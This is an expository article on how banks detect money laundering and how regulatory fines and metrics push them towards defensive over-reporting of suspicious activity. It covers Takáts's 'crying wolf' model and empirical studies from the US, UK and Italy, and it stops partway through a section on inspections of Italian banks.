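# Metric gaming and defensive behaviour in automated financial crime detection

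## How do banks look for money laundering, and what are they judged on?

Money laundering makes money from crime look lawful, so that criminals can spend or invest it. A drug dealer might pay cash into a restaurant's account and book it as takings, or move it through a chain of companies until the trail is hard to follow. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, cite an estimate by United Nations officials that laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4% of the world economy. The range is wide because laundering is hard to measure. It has no direct victim to report it, unlike the theft of a credit card, so it can go unnoticed for longer than other financial crime.

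Governments rely on banks to spot money laundering. Anti-money-laundering (AML) refers to the laws, and internal controls at firms, that aim to detect and deter the handling of criminal proceeds. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards, which give banks two main duties. Banks must know who their customers are and how risky they are, and they must monitor what customers do and report what looks suspicious. In the United States, these duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments.

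Regulators fine banks that fail in these duties, and examiners inspect their procedures. Hardly anyone measures how much crime a bank's monitoring prevents. Critics, many of them bankers, argue that monitoring has therefore become a way to protect the bank from its regulator. They point to reports that nobody needs, alert settings that suit the bank's workload, and whole groups of customers who lose their accounts. Testing these claims requires some knowledge of how monitoring works.

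### From payment to report

Suppose a café owner pays $6,000 in cash into her account one Monday, $7,500 a week later and $8,000 the week after that. Her bank runs transaction monitoring, which is software that scans payments and accounts and raises alerts for people to review. Greg Baer's evidence to the US Senate, in *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance* (2018), gives an example of the sort of rule that vendors sell, which looks for three cash deposits of between $5,000 and $10,000 within three weeks. Her third deposit meets this rule, so the software raises an alert.

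Many banks still work with fixed rules like this one. The manual for US bank examiners, in the chapter FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* (the FFIEC is a joint council of the federal bank regulators), also describes "intelligent" systems, which compare a customer's activity with her own past or with a group of similar customers. Jensen and Iosifidis write the general case as a probability. A model takes the features *x* of a transaction, such as its size, timing and destination, and estimates

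F(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

where *y* = 1 means that the bank should report the transaction. The system raises an alarm whenever F(x) reaches a chosen value ε, the alert threshold. In this set-up *y* stands for "reportable", which is a different matter from whether a crime took place. Software is not the only source of alerts, either. A teller may notice something odd, or a grand jury subpoena may arrive and prompt the bank to look at the account.

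An analyst reviews the alert. She looks at the account's history, what the bank knows about the café, and perhaps the local press. If a street festival explains the cash, she closes the alert and notes why. Most alerts end this way. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a finding that over 98% of alerts can be false. If she finds no good explanation, she opens a case, gathers documents and recommends a report. A senior person or a committee then decides.

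A suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, is a confidential report of suspected crime that a firm sends to the authorities. Under the main US test, a bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money may involve laundering or another crime, that the customer has arranged the transactions to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank does not have to establish that a crime occurred, because investigation is the job of the police. The US Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment", and two careful analysts could well disagree about the same case.

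The bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when the bank has reviewed the activity and concluded that it is suspicious, not when the alert is raised. Under the manual, the bank need only complete that review within a "reasonable period of time".

The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which receives and analyses such reports. In the US this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. A detective may one day search for the café owner's name and find the report, but quite possibly nobody will ever open it.

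If she had paid in $12,000 on a single day, the bank would have filed a currency transaction report (CTR) instead. US law requires one for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious, so no analyst has to make a judgement. The limit is public, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring or smurfing. Deliberate splitting is itself a ground for a SAR, which is why a monitoring rule may look for cash deposits just below the limit. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an order that sets a lower limit in parts of the south-western border region, where money-transfer and similar firms must report cash transactions from $1,000.

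Banks have had to file SARs in their present form since April 1996, and according to Baer, the dollar thresholds had not risen in the 21 years before he testified. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still considering an increase for both kinds of report in September 2026. Meanwhile, inflation has pushed transactions of ever smaller real value over the thresholds.

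FinCEN received 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day. It also received 21.5 million CTRs in 2025, up from 20.6 million three years earlier. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers submit reports to FinCEN. A bank may report the same customer again while the activity continues, so the number of SARs does not equal the number of suspects.

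### Why the bank seldom hears back

The café owner will not learn that her bank has reported her, because US law forbids a bank to disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the person it concerns. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and put the people who file in danger. The bank may still ask her where the cash came from, and may even tell her that it is closing her account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal a SAR. The rule makes sense for investigations, but a customer with a good explanation may never get the chance to correct the record.

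Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. If an investigator asks for supporting documents, the bank can infer that the report attracted interest. Otherwise, it usually does not know whether the report led to an arrest, cleared the customer or went unread. Congress intended the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 to bring "more routine and systemic" feedback among banks, regulators and law enforcement, according to FinCEN's proposed rules, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). FinCEN counts its meetings with banks and police among its feedback loops, but the topics it lists are broad, such as fraud, cartels and fentanyl. Banks can learn from these meetings what to look for, but not whether they were right about a particular customer.

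### Four outcomes, two of them hidden

An alert system can raise an alert on innocent activity (a false positive) or fail to raise one on criminal activity (a false negative). The table shows an invented bank with 100,000 accounts, 50 of which are used to launder money.

| | Laundering | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 30 | 98,970 | 99,000 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

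Of the 1,000 alerts, 980 are false positives, close to the 98% reported in the literature. False alarms far outnumber true ones mainly because launderers are so rare, and the system has flagged only a small share of the innocent customers, fewer than 1%. An account with an alert is 40 times as likely to be a laundering account as one picked at random (2% against 0.05%).

Recall is the share of all true cases that the system catches, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. Alert yield is the share of alerts that end in a report. If the analysts report the 20 guilty accounts and no others, the yield is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. In that case it equals precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Yield and recall can move in opposite directions. Suppose the bank raises its threshold, which halves the alerts to 500 but reduces the number of launderers caught to 15. If the analysts again make no mistakes,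 yield rises to 3% and recall falls to 30%.

In practice, the bank can fill in only the right-hand column of this table, the 1,000 alerts and the 99,000 accounts without one. It also knows which alerts it reported, but not which of the reported customers were guilty, because it rarely learns the outcomes. The 30 launderers in the second row are even harder to identify because nobody looked at them. The bank can easily compute alert yield from its own files, but it needs evidence from outside the alert system to measure recall.

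### Who judges the bank, and what they can see

Examiners from the banking regulators do most of the judging. Auditors also judge banks, and since 1992 US law has listed an independent audit among the basic parts of an AML programme, along with internal controls, a compliance officer and staff training. FinCEN can impose civil penalties, which totalled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 across one bank, one cash-transport company and one card club. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal cases.

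These people face the same gaps in the table as the bank does, and cannot count the launderers whom nobody noticed. But an examiner can read the written procedures and the analysts' notes, count the alerts and the reports, see how many alerts are waiting for review and for how long, and check filing dates against the 30-day limit.

The manual acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. It tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding, and to use individual decisions to test that process. A bank that followed its own procedures and chose not to file should not be criticised unless the failure is significant or there are signs of bad faith. There is a fair argument for this, since almost any missed launderer looks obvious in hindsight, and a regulator who punished every miss would be asking for the impossible. But a sound process,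 in this sense, is mostly a matter of documents. The manual tells banks to record the specific reason for filing or not filing, and to be able to explain every threshold. (On decisions not to file, it now refers examiners to newer guidance from October 2025.) Banks can also be penalised separately for a lack of candour towards the regulator. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information, and Morrison Foerster point out that the penalty did not concern the underlying AML conduct.

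Baer, who was president of the Clearing House Association, gave the Senate the banking industry's view. The association is an advocacy group tied to a payments company that 25 large banks own. Baer argued that the police and security services know whether a bank's reports help, but examiners grade the bank, and they look at what they can count: alerts, SARs and compliance staff. He compared this to rating police officers solely on tickets and arrests, regardless of how serious the offences were. He did not blame the examiners, because he saw that their incentives push them this way. They get no credit when a bank helps to crack a case, since they have no part in it, but they take the blame if a corrupt official turns out to be a customer, so it is safest for them to demand more alerts and paperwork.

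Baer's most concrete evidence concerned staff. Bank of America had about 800 people working full time on AML and sanctions, but only a little over half of them looked for suspicious customers or activity. The rest wrote policies, checked data quality, documented decisions and dealt with tests and examinations. The figure is informative but hard to interpret, because some of that checking presumably improves the search. Banks also have an interest in the argument, since they pay for compliance and would gain from lighter supervision. Baer's claim that examinations focus on "the SAR that was not filed" contradicts the manual's instructions to examiners. The claim could still be true if examiners are stricter in practice than their instructions, but his testimony gives no count of examinations that would settle it.

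The government has since reached much the same view. When FinCEN announced new draft rules in April 2026, it quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork". Bessent wants to cut the burden on banks, so this is not independent confirmation either. FinCEN (2026) also states in the proposal's summary that the existing rules "do not provide standards for program effectiveness", which carries more weight because anyone can check it against the regulations. The drafts would direct supervisors to focus on significant or systemic failures rather than technical ones.

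The goal is less crime, or at least information that helps the police fight it. Banks are judged on measurable proxies for that goal: alerts raised, reports filed, deadlines met and files complete. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target, because those being judged find ways to improve the number without improving the result it used to indicate. In the invented bank, the analysts could report 100 of the 1,000 alerts, to be safe, instead of only the 20 on guilty customers. Alert yield would rise from 2% to 10% and the number of reports would increase fivefold, but the same 30 launderers would still be moving their money.

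## Why would a bank report activity it does not find suspicious?

A bank may report activity it does not find suspicious to avoid blame for missing something. This is called defensive filing. Reporting a customer an analyst believes is innocent takes perhaps an hour or two of her time, but if she closes the alert and the customer turns out to be a launderer, the bank may have to pay a fine. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, mention that compliance officers at several banks call these filings "defensive reports" or "cover-my-ass reports".

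One report of activity a bank does not find suspicious does little damage, but a great many could do a lot, because investigators use reports to decide where to look. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts gave the first formal analysis of this problem and concluded that a moderate fine for missed laundering makes banks' reports informative, while a very large one makes them worthless.

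### The crying wolf model

The model has a bank, a government and a single transaction, which may be money laundering. The table lists the model's quantities, with values for a worked example. The amounts of money have no currency, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| α | chance that the transaction is laundering | 0.1 |
| δ | precision of the bank's signal | 0.9 |
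| m | cost to the bank of monitoring | 0.5 |
| c | cost to the bank of filing a report | 0.1 |
| ρh | benefit to society of prosecuting a laundering case | 100 |
| k | cost parameter for government investigation | 50 |
| F | fine for an unreported case that is later prosecuted | varies |

The bank moves first. If it pays *m* to monitor, it receives either a high or a low signal. Laundering produces a high signal with probability δ, and a legal transaction produces a low one with the same probability. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at cost *c*. A bank that has not monitored cannot report because it lacks the details a report requires.

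The government sees only whether the bank has filed a report. It then chooses an investigation effort *I*, the probability that it discovers the truth, at a cost of kI². Prosecuting any laundering it uncovers is worth ρh, where *h* is the harm that laundering does and ρ is the portion of it that prosecution prevents. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays the fine. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

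In the example, 9% of all transactions are laundering with a high signal (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are legal with a high signal (0.9 × 0.1), so a high signal means a 50% chance of laundering. The other 82% of transactions have a low signal. Laundering with a low signal makes up 1% of all transactions, so a low signal means about a 1.2% chance of laundering. Takáts calls these two probabilities β₁ and β₀.

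If the government believes that a transaction has probability *q* of being laundering, it gains qρhI − kI² from investigating, which is greatest when

I = qρh / 2k.

With these numbers ρh/2k equals 1, so the best effort is *q*. If the bank reports only high signals, the government investigates reported transactions with probability 50% and unreported ones with probability 1.2%. If the reports carry no information, it has to investigate every transaction with the same probability, 10%.

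### How large should the fine be?

Suppose the government expects the bank to report only high signals, and investigates accordingly. Write I₀ for its effort on unreported transactions (0.0122 in the example) and *p* for the probability of a high signal (0.18). The bank has three sensible options:

- It can do nothing, which costs it αI₀F in expected fines.
- It can monitor and report only high signals. This costs m + pc, plus α(1 − δ)I₀F in expected fines for laundering that gave a low signal.
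- It can monitor and report everything, which costs m + c and removes any risk of a fine.

The next table gives the bank's expected cost per transaction at three levels of fine.

| Bank's choice | F = 300 | F = 600 | F = 900 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| Report only high signals | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Report everything | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the fine is 300, the bank would rather risk it than pay for monitoring. If the fine is 600, the bank monitors transactions and reports selectively, which is what the government wants. If the fine is 900, the bank reports everything, because even the small risk of being fined over a low-signal transaction costs more than the extra paperwork.

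The lower limit of the useful range, F\*, is the fine at which monitoring begins to pay. Monitoring with selective reports saves the bank αδI₀F in expected fines and costs it m + pc, so

F\* = (m + pc) / (αδI₀) = 0.518 / (0.09 × 0.0122) ≈ 472.

The upper limit, F\*\*, is the point at which the bank becomes willing to report a low signal too. A report costs *c*. Leaving the transaction unreported costs β₀I₀F, the chance that it is laundering times the chance that the government finds out times the fine. The two are equal at

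F\*\* = c / (β₀I₀) = 0.1 / (0.0122 × 0.0122) ≈ 672.

When the fine is between 472 and 672, the government prosecutes 4.5% of all transactions as laundering, while 10% actually are. Nearly all of these prosecutions come from the reported group (0.09 × 0.5). Above 672, banks report every transaction, so the government goes back to investigating everything at 10%. The prosecution rate then falls to 1.0% (0.1 × 0.1), the same as with no fines and no reports.

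The government uncovers the truth about 10% of transactions in either case, but when reports are informative, nearly half of those transactions turn out to be laundering. The government also pays more to investigate them, since by assumption each extra bit of certainty about the same transaction costs more than the last. Even so, after the costs of investigation, monitoring and reporting, enforcement yields a net benefit of about 1.74 per transaction when fines are inside the band, compared with 0.5 when there are no fines. Enforcement loses 0.1 per transaction when fines are above the band, because the bank is paying to monitor customers and write uninformative reports.

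Below the band, a fine under about 58 is too small to make the bank monitor. (The formula printed in the 2006 paper omits a factor of α, which would put this limit near 6.) Between 58 and 472, there is no stable outcome in which neither side randomises, the only kind Takáts considers. If the bank does not monitor, the government investigates everything at 10%, which makes monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Once the bank starts to send useful reports, the government investigates the rest less, and the bank no longer has a reason to monitor.

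The collapse at 672 is sudden because the model has only two signals. A real analyst's suspicion varies by degree, so a bank under growing pressure would probably lower its standard little by little, and reports would lose value gradually. The example also uses a laundering rate far above that of real payments, and both limits rise as laundering becomes rarer. The model therefore gives a reason to expect over-reporting when fines are high, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a particular $50 million fine is too much.

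### Why a worse crime can call for a smaller fine

A bank decides whether to report based on the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the model, a fine that works well can therefore cause over-reporting once laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by half, so that ρh goes from 100 to 150, the government investigates harder, including transactions without a report, and an unreported case is more likely to come to light. The range of fines that work well drops to about 315 to 448, and a fine of 600, which worked well before, now makes the bank report everything.

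Takáts applied this to the United States after the attacks of September 2001. The government came to see laundering as more dangerous, so it investigated more and raised fines. He considered the higher fines an intuitive mistake. His reasoning depends on the government investigating unreported transactions as hard as seems worthwhile at the time. If it could commit to investigating fewer of them, it could keep a higher fine without changing the bank's choice.

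The upper limit, F\*\*, is proportional to *c*, the bank's cost of filing a report, because only that cost discourages the bank from reporting low signals. Takáts therefore proposes that the authorities charge banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 0.1 doubles *c* to 0.2, and the band moves from 472–672 to about 488–1,345. The lower limit hardly changes because a selective bank pays the fee on only 18% of transactions. The upper limit doubles, which gives a regulator who does not know the exact numbers much more room for error.

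The argument for charging banks a fee for each report is that every extra report makes the others a little less useful, and the bank that files it does not bear that loss. The fee would make the bank take the loss into account. The authorities could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without adding to the industry's total costs. Takáts also suggests lower fines, or a "safe harbor" period in which banks with a good reporting record would face no fines.

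Cheaper reports have the opposite effect. He cited an official estimate that a SAR took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, and warned that technology would probably reduce the cost. If software halves *c* to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the upper limit falls to about 336 while the lower one stays near 464, so no fine makes the bank both monitor and report selectively. If the cost of monitoring also halves, the band becomes about 236 to 336, and the regulator would need to cut its fines by roughly half. Better signals help more. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 in the original example moves the band to about 931 to 2,958, because the bank can be more confident that a low signal is harmless.

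### Two tasks and one incentive

Takáts links the case for a fee to an older result about workers with more than one duty. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but critics expect them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests do not measure.

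The size of the best bonus depends on how far the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort. If test scores measure the first kind perfectly and nothing measures the second, the best rate of pay for the first is

b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the teacher withdraws from the second task for each extra unit she puts into the first. Suppose an hour of test practice is worth 10 to the school but displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth 30 an hour. Then *b* is 10 − 15, or −5. A bonus for test scores would do harm even though higher scores are worth having, so the school should pay a flat salary.

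Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home-building contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder with such a bonus might hurry through work whose quality the owner cannot easily measure. However, they assume that people do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, as many teachers and builders do.

A bank also has two tasks, to monitor its customers and to select the few who deserve attention. A fine for missed cases encourages both up to a point, since the bank must monitor before it can report anything. Beyond F\*\*, the risk of being fined becomes too great and the bank gives up selecting. This differs slightly from the case of the teacher, who neglects her second task because she is short of time, but the remedies are similar. The authorities can weaken the incentive that is too strong, or add a second one, such as the fee, for the task that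 nobody rewards.

### Do US figures fit the model?

Takáts compared his predictions with American data from the mid-1990s to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences, including those imposed on individuals and non-bank firms, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002, FinCEN began to levy fines for neglected SAR duties, and the annual total grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004.

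Filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions also grew, by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000 and 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. The comparison covers only these institutions because the law had meanwhile extended the duty to file to casinos and money-transfer firms, which inflated the overall total. But laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, whether measured by cases that prosecutors opened or cases that ended in the year.

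He also quoted FinCEN, which worried in 2005 that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". The model predicts this behaviour. FinCEN receives the reports, so it is well placed to notice the behaviour, but it did not measure how common it was.

The fall in prosecutions is weaker evidence than it looks. It began after 1999, before the Patriot Act of 2001 and before FinCEN's first fines for failing to file SARs, although other penalties were already rising. After 2001, investigators may have shifted from money laundering cases to terrorism cases, or prosecutors may have come to prefer different charges. The data cover one country for less than a decade, so there is no comparison that would separate these explanations.

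Fewer prosecutions could also mean less laundering. Takáts ruled this out by citing estimates that laundering stayed at around 8% of US GDP. Those estimates are rough, as he acknowledges, and they look steady partly because criminal earnings fell from 2.8% to 2.3% of GDP between 1995 and 2000 while tax evasion rose from 5.2% to 5.6%. If prosecutors pursue drug money more readily than unpaid tax, the supply of cases may have shrunk even though the total barely changed.

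His figures also cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so a report that helped to convict a drug dealer mainly of dealing would not appear. Jensen and colleagues cite Italian research which found that many proceedings prompted by reports concerned other crimes. They also stress how much has to happen between a report and a conviction. The FIU must pick out the report, investigators must take it up, and prosecutors and courts must have time for the case. A shortage at any of these stages could keep convictions flat even if the reports were excellent.

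Like the United States, the Netherlands moved from fixed reporting rules to a system that relies on banks' own judgement of risk. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, concluded that Dutch banks did not over-report. Dutch reports fell and convictions rose, while in the United States reports rose and convictions fell. They attribute the contrast to legal culture, which is adversarial in the United States and more cooperative in the Netherlands. That fits the idea that fear of punishment drives over-reporting, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot prove it.

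The later growth in American reports is equally ambiguous. SARs rose from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 1.7 million in 2014, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024). Judge and Kashyap consider it hard to tell from the available data whether this reflects defensive filing or a combination of more fraud and better detection. Statistical tests on European data have given mixed answers. For example, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the additional reports were not all of poor quality.

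### Does a false report really cost the bank nothing?

In the model, banks are penalised only for missed cases, which is close to American practice. Judge and Kashyap note that the Patriot Act widened the legal protection for firms that file SARs and tightened the secrecy around the reports, so a wrongly reported customer has little recourse against the bank.

Under the examiners' manual, sound procedures matter more than individual missed cases, but Takáts replies in a footnote that the real test of a bank's procedures is whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious. If examiners did follow the manual closely, a bank with good records would have less to fear from a missed case and less reason to over-report.

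The model leaves out the work of documenting a decision not to report. The analyst has to write something whether or not she files, so *c* should be the extra work that a report takes compared with a well-documented refusal. If the refusal takes half as long as a report, the upper limit of the band falls by half. Record-keeping rules meant to ensure careful decisions therefore make reporting more attractive.

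Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, instead assume that banks aim mainly for accuracy and that false reports can damage a bank's reputation. In their model, the evidence against customers varies in strength, and the bank reports anyone above a cutoff. Criminals also respond, and a person launders money if the gain exceeds the extra risk of punishment that comes from being guilty rather than innocent.

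If the bank reports everyone, the guilty face no greater chance of trouble than the innocent, so over-reporting weakens deterrence as well as wasting investigators' time. But in their model, when most customers are honest, a bank can reduce its total errors by reporting less than deterrence requires. Discouraging crime may therefore require some excess false reports, which is a reason for caution in judging banks by their share of false reports.

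### What if the bank has something to hide?

Economists often recommend harsh penalties for crimes that are hard to detect. Takáts departs from this advice because he sees banks as "honest informants" and argues that heavy fines distort the information they provide. In his model, the bank earns nothing from the transaction, so it has no financial reason to protect the customer.

Real banks have an incentive to protect valuable customers. Suppose the fine is 600, inside the original band, and the bank receives a high signal about a wealthy client. If it doesn't report him, its expected fine is 0.5 × 0.0122 × 600, or about 3.7. A report costs 0.1. If reporting him would also lose the bank business worth more than 3.6, it does better not to report. A larger fine would lead the bank to report this client, but also to report thousands of ordinary customers without good reason. A single bank could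 therefore file too many reports on small customers and too few on large ones, and neither problem would be visible from its total number of reports.

Judge and Kashyap describe cases that do not seem to fit the picture of an honest informant. In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement with FinCEN and others, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen accused it of having "turned a blind eye to its legal obligations in the pursuit of profit". Lower fines would have been a poor remedy for such a firm. Binance is not a bank, but in 2020 journalists obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, mostly SARs, which exposed serious weaknesses in the controls of five of the largest global banks.

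*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) analyses a setting in which under-reporting is the main danger. Banks share what they learn about risky customers through a common detection model. Every bank benefits from better detection, but each pays for its own investigations and may lose customers to competitors, so each is tempted to understate the risks it sees. In a simulation on synthetic transactions, compulsory sharing without better incentives achieved 56% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 54% without sharing. These figures illustrate the theory and do not describe any actual banking system, but they suggest that whether banks over-report or under-report depends on who bears which costs, and that a rule designed to prevent one could easily worsen the other.

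### Can a longer report or a better database help?

The dilution in the crying wolf model depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. If the bank could also convey how suspicious it finds each case, reporting everything would do much less harm, because the government could rank the 50% cases above the 1.2% cases.

Ni and colleagues propose a scheme in which banks submit probabilities and a scoring rule rewards them according to how well these match the outcomes. Under one common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for laundering and 0 otherwise. A bank that believes the risk is 1.2% minimises its expected penalty by stating 1.2%, so it gains nothing from exaggerating. However, the scheme needs someone to establish the true outcome,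 which never happens for most reported customers.

Real SARs contain more than a yes or no, because they include a written account of what happened in which a careful analyst can make clear how worried she is. In the model, she could be frank even in a defensive report, since filing protects the bank whatever the text says. But she isn't rewarded for being frank, and a vague account takes less time to write. Narratives therefore reduce dilution only to the extent that analysts make them informative and a person or software reads them.

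A searchable database changes the problem more. In the model, the government starts from the reports and decides which transactions to investigate, whereas a detective who already has a suspect can search by name. Thousands of reports about other people do not hinder that search, and even a weak report about the suspect may contain the account number or business partner the detective needs. Wider reporting could therefore help such searches. Judge and Kashyap likewise allow that better technology might extract something useful from many weak signals and so justify more reports.

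A search by name, however, finds only people the police already know about. To find an unknown launderer, someone has to pick the report about him out of millions, and each needless report makes that harder.

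## Do banks in fact over-report?

In *Remarks of William J. Fox* (Fox, 2004), FinCEN's director told a seminar of bankers and lawyers that banks were filing more and more reports on activity that "really is not suspicious", often because their lawyers or risk managers advised it. He said FinCEN had "both empirical and anecdotal evidence" of this but gave no figures.

Fox put much of the blame on the government. Regulators and prosecutors had taken action against several banks since the spring, and most bankers heard only the name of the bank and the size of the penalty. In one case, federal prosecutors in Mississippi had deferred a criminal case against a bank after it agreed to forfeit $40 million, partly for failing to file reports. Fox feared that if banks came to see prosecution as a routine risk, they would report anything unusual. He had also heard "too many stories" of examiners who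 judged a bank by comparing the number of reports it filed with the number filed by banks of similar size. A bank that files fewer reports than its peers looks lax to such an examiner, so every bank has a reason to file as many as the others.

He accepted that computer storage was cheap and that software might one day sort the good reports from the bad. But he objected that needless reports make the others less valuable to the police and put innocent people's dealings into a government database.

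The speech carries some weight because FinCEN had imposed some of the penalties that Fox was criticising. But he was speaking to the industry that had complained to him, and part of his evidence came from bankers. The speech is good evidence that defensive filing existed, but not of how much there was.

Measuring over-reporting requires deciding what counts as too many reports. A report on an innocent customer is not necessarily a mistake, because the law requires suspicion, not proof. Fox meant by over-reporting the filing of reports that fail the legal test of suspicion. An economist might mean reports that cost more than they are worth to investigators, and a statistician might mean more reports than similar banks file. A bank can over-report in one sense but not the others, and the studies below use different senses.

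### Reading the reports

The most direct way to look for defensive filing is to check a sample of reports against the law. The Law Commission (2019), which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, reviewed the British reporting system and concluded that too many low-quality reports were undermining it. British businesses had filed over 470,000 reports in the previous year, according to Willkie's *UK Law Commission looks to improve AML enforcement* (2019).

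The Law Commission used a sample of "hundreds of SARs", as the law firm Debevoise (2019) describes it, to work out what its proposed reforms would change. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2019), reports that in 15% of them the reporter had not met the legal threshold of suspicion. Only 52.4% gave reasonable grounds, meaning at least one objective fact that supported the suspicion, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anti money laundering Law Commission proposes reforms to the SARs regime* (2019). The remaining third or so presumably passed the legal test on little more than a hunch, since British law does not require a suspicion to be reasonable.

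Mayer Brown extrapolate the 15% to 4,121 unnecessary reports. But 15% of 470,000 would be about 70,000, so the smaller figure must refer to only about 27,500 reports. These were probably requests for consent, which were at the centre of the Commission's reforms. Someone who suspects that property comes from crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead with a transaction, and that consent is a defence against a later money laundering charge. If the sample came from these requests, the 15% may not apply to ordinary reports. Banks may request consent only when they have a real worry, because a request can hold up a customer's payment. But a bank officer who could be prosecuted personally may request it whenever she has any doubt. Willkie list this personal liability among the causes of over-reporting, along with unclear legal terms and a very broad definition of criminal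 property.

The reviewers also could not tell from the text of a report whether the reporter was actually suspicious. A hurried report on a real suspect might fail the test, and a polished report on a customer whom nobody suspected might pass. Still, 15% is the closest thing to a direct measurement of defensive filing in Fox's sense. The figure is well above negligible but far below the extreme case of the crying wolf model, in which banks report everything.

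### Comparing banks with their peers

Nobody can read every report, and a raw count is hard to interpret because banks differ in size and in the places they serve. Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, therefore estimated how many reports one would expect from each Italian bank in each province where it operates. They used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would allow. In its usual form, the expected number of reports is

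μ = exp(β₀ + β₁A + β₂L + β₃E),

where *A* stands for measures of the bank's activity in the province, *L* for the local risk of laundering and *E* for the size of the local economy. The data determine the β coefficients. The bank's score is the gap between its actual and expected reports, scaled by how much such counts normally vary. If similar banks in similar provinces file about 20 reports, a bank that files 60 may be over-reporting and a bank that files two may be missing things.

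Gara and colleagues calculated these scores for 736 banks using 2011 data. More than half the banks scored below zero. Scores ranged from −3.3 to 14.5, on a scale where anything beyond 2 or 3 is unusual, so a few banks were filing far more reports than the model predicted.

The method compares banks only with one another, as the examiners in Fox's stories did with cruder adjustments. If every bank filed 50% more reports out of caution, the expected numbers would rise too and no bank would stand out. A bank with unusually many criminal customers, for reasons the regression misses, would also look overcautious even if it reported only what it saw. A high score is a good reason to inspect a bank's files, but it does not establish that the bank over-reports.

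### What inspections do to Italian banks

Gara and colleagues followed the same 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when 325 of them had an inspection. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change at an inspected bank with the change at other banks over the same period:

effect = (after − before, inspected) − (after − before, not inspected).

The second bracket removes anything that affected all banks at once, such as a change in the law. Inspectors do not choose banks at random, so the researchers also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, number of past reports and Gara–Pauselli score.

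An inspection led a bank to file about 3.6 more reports per quarter, or 18% of the average of 20. The Italian FIU rates every report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. Reports rated 0 to 2 increased by about 1.6 per quarter, and those rated 3 to 5 by about 1.7.

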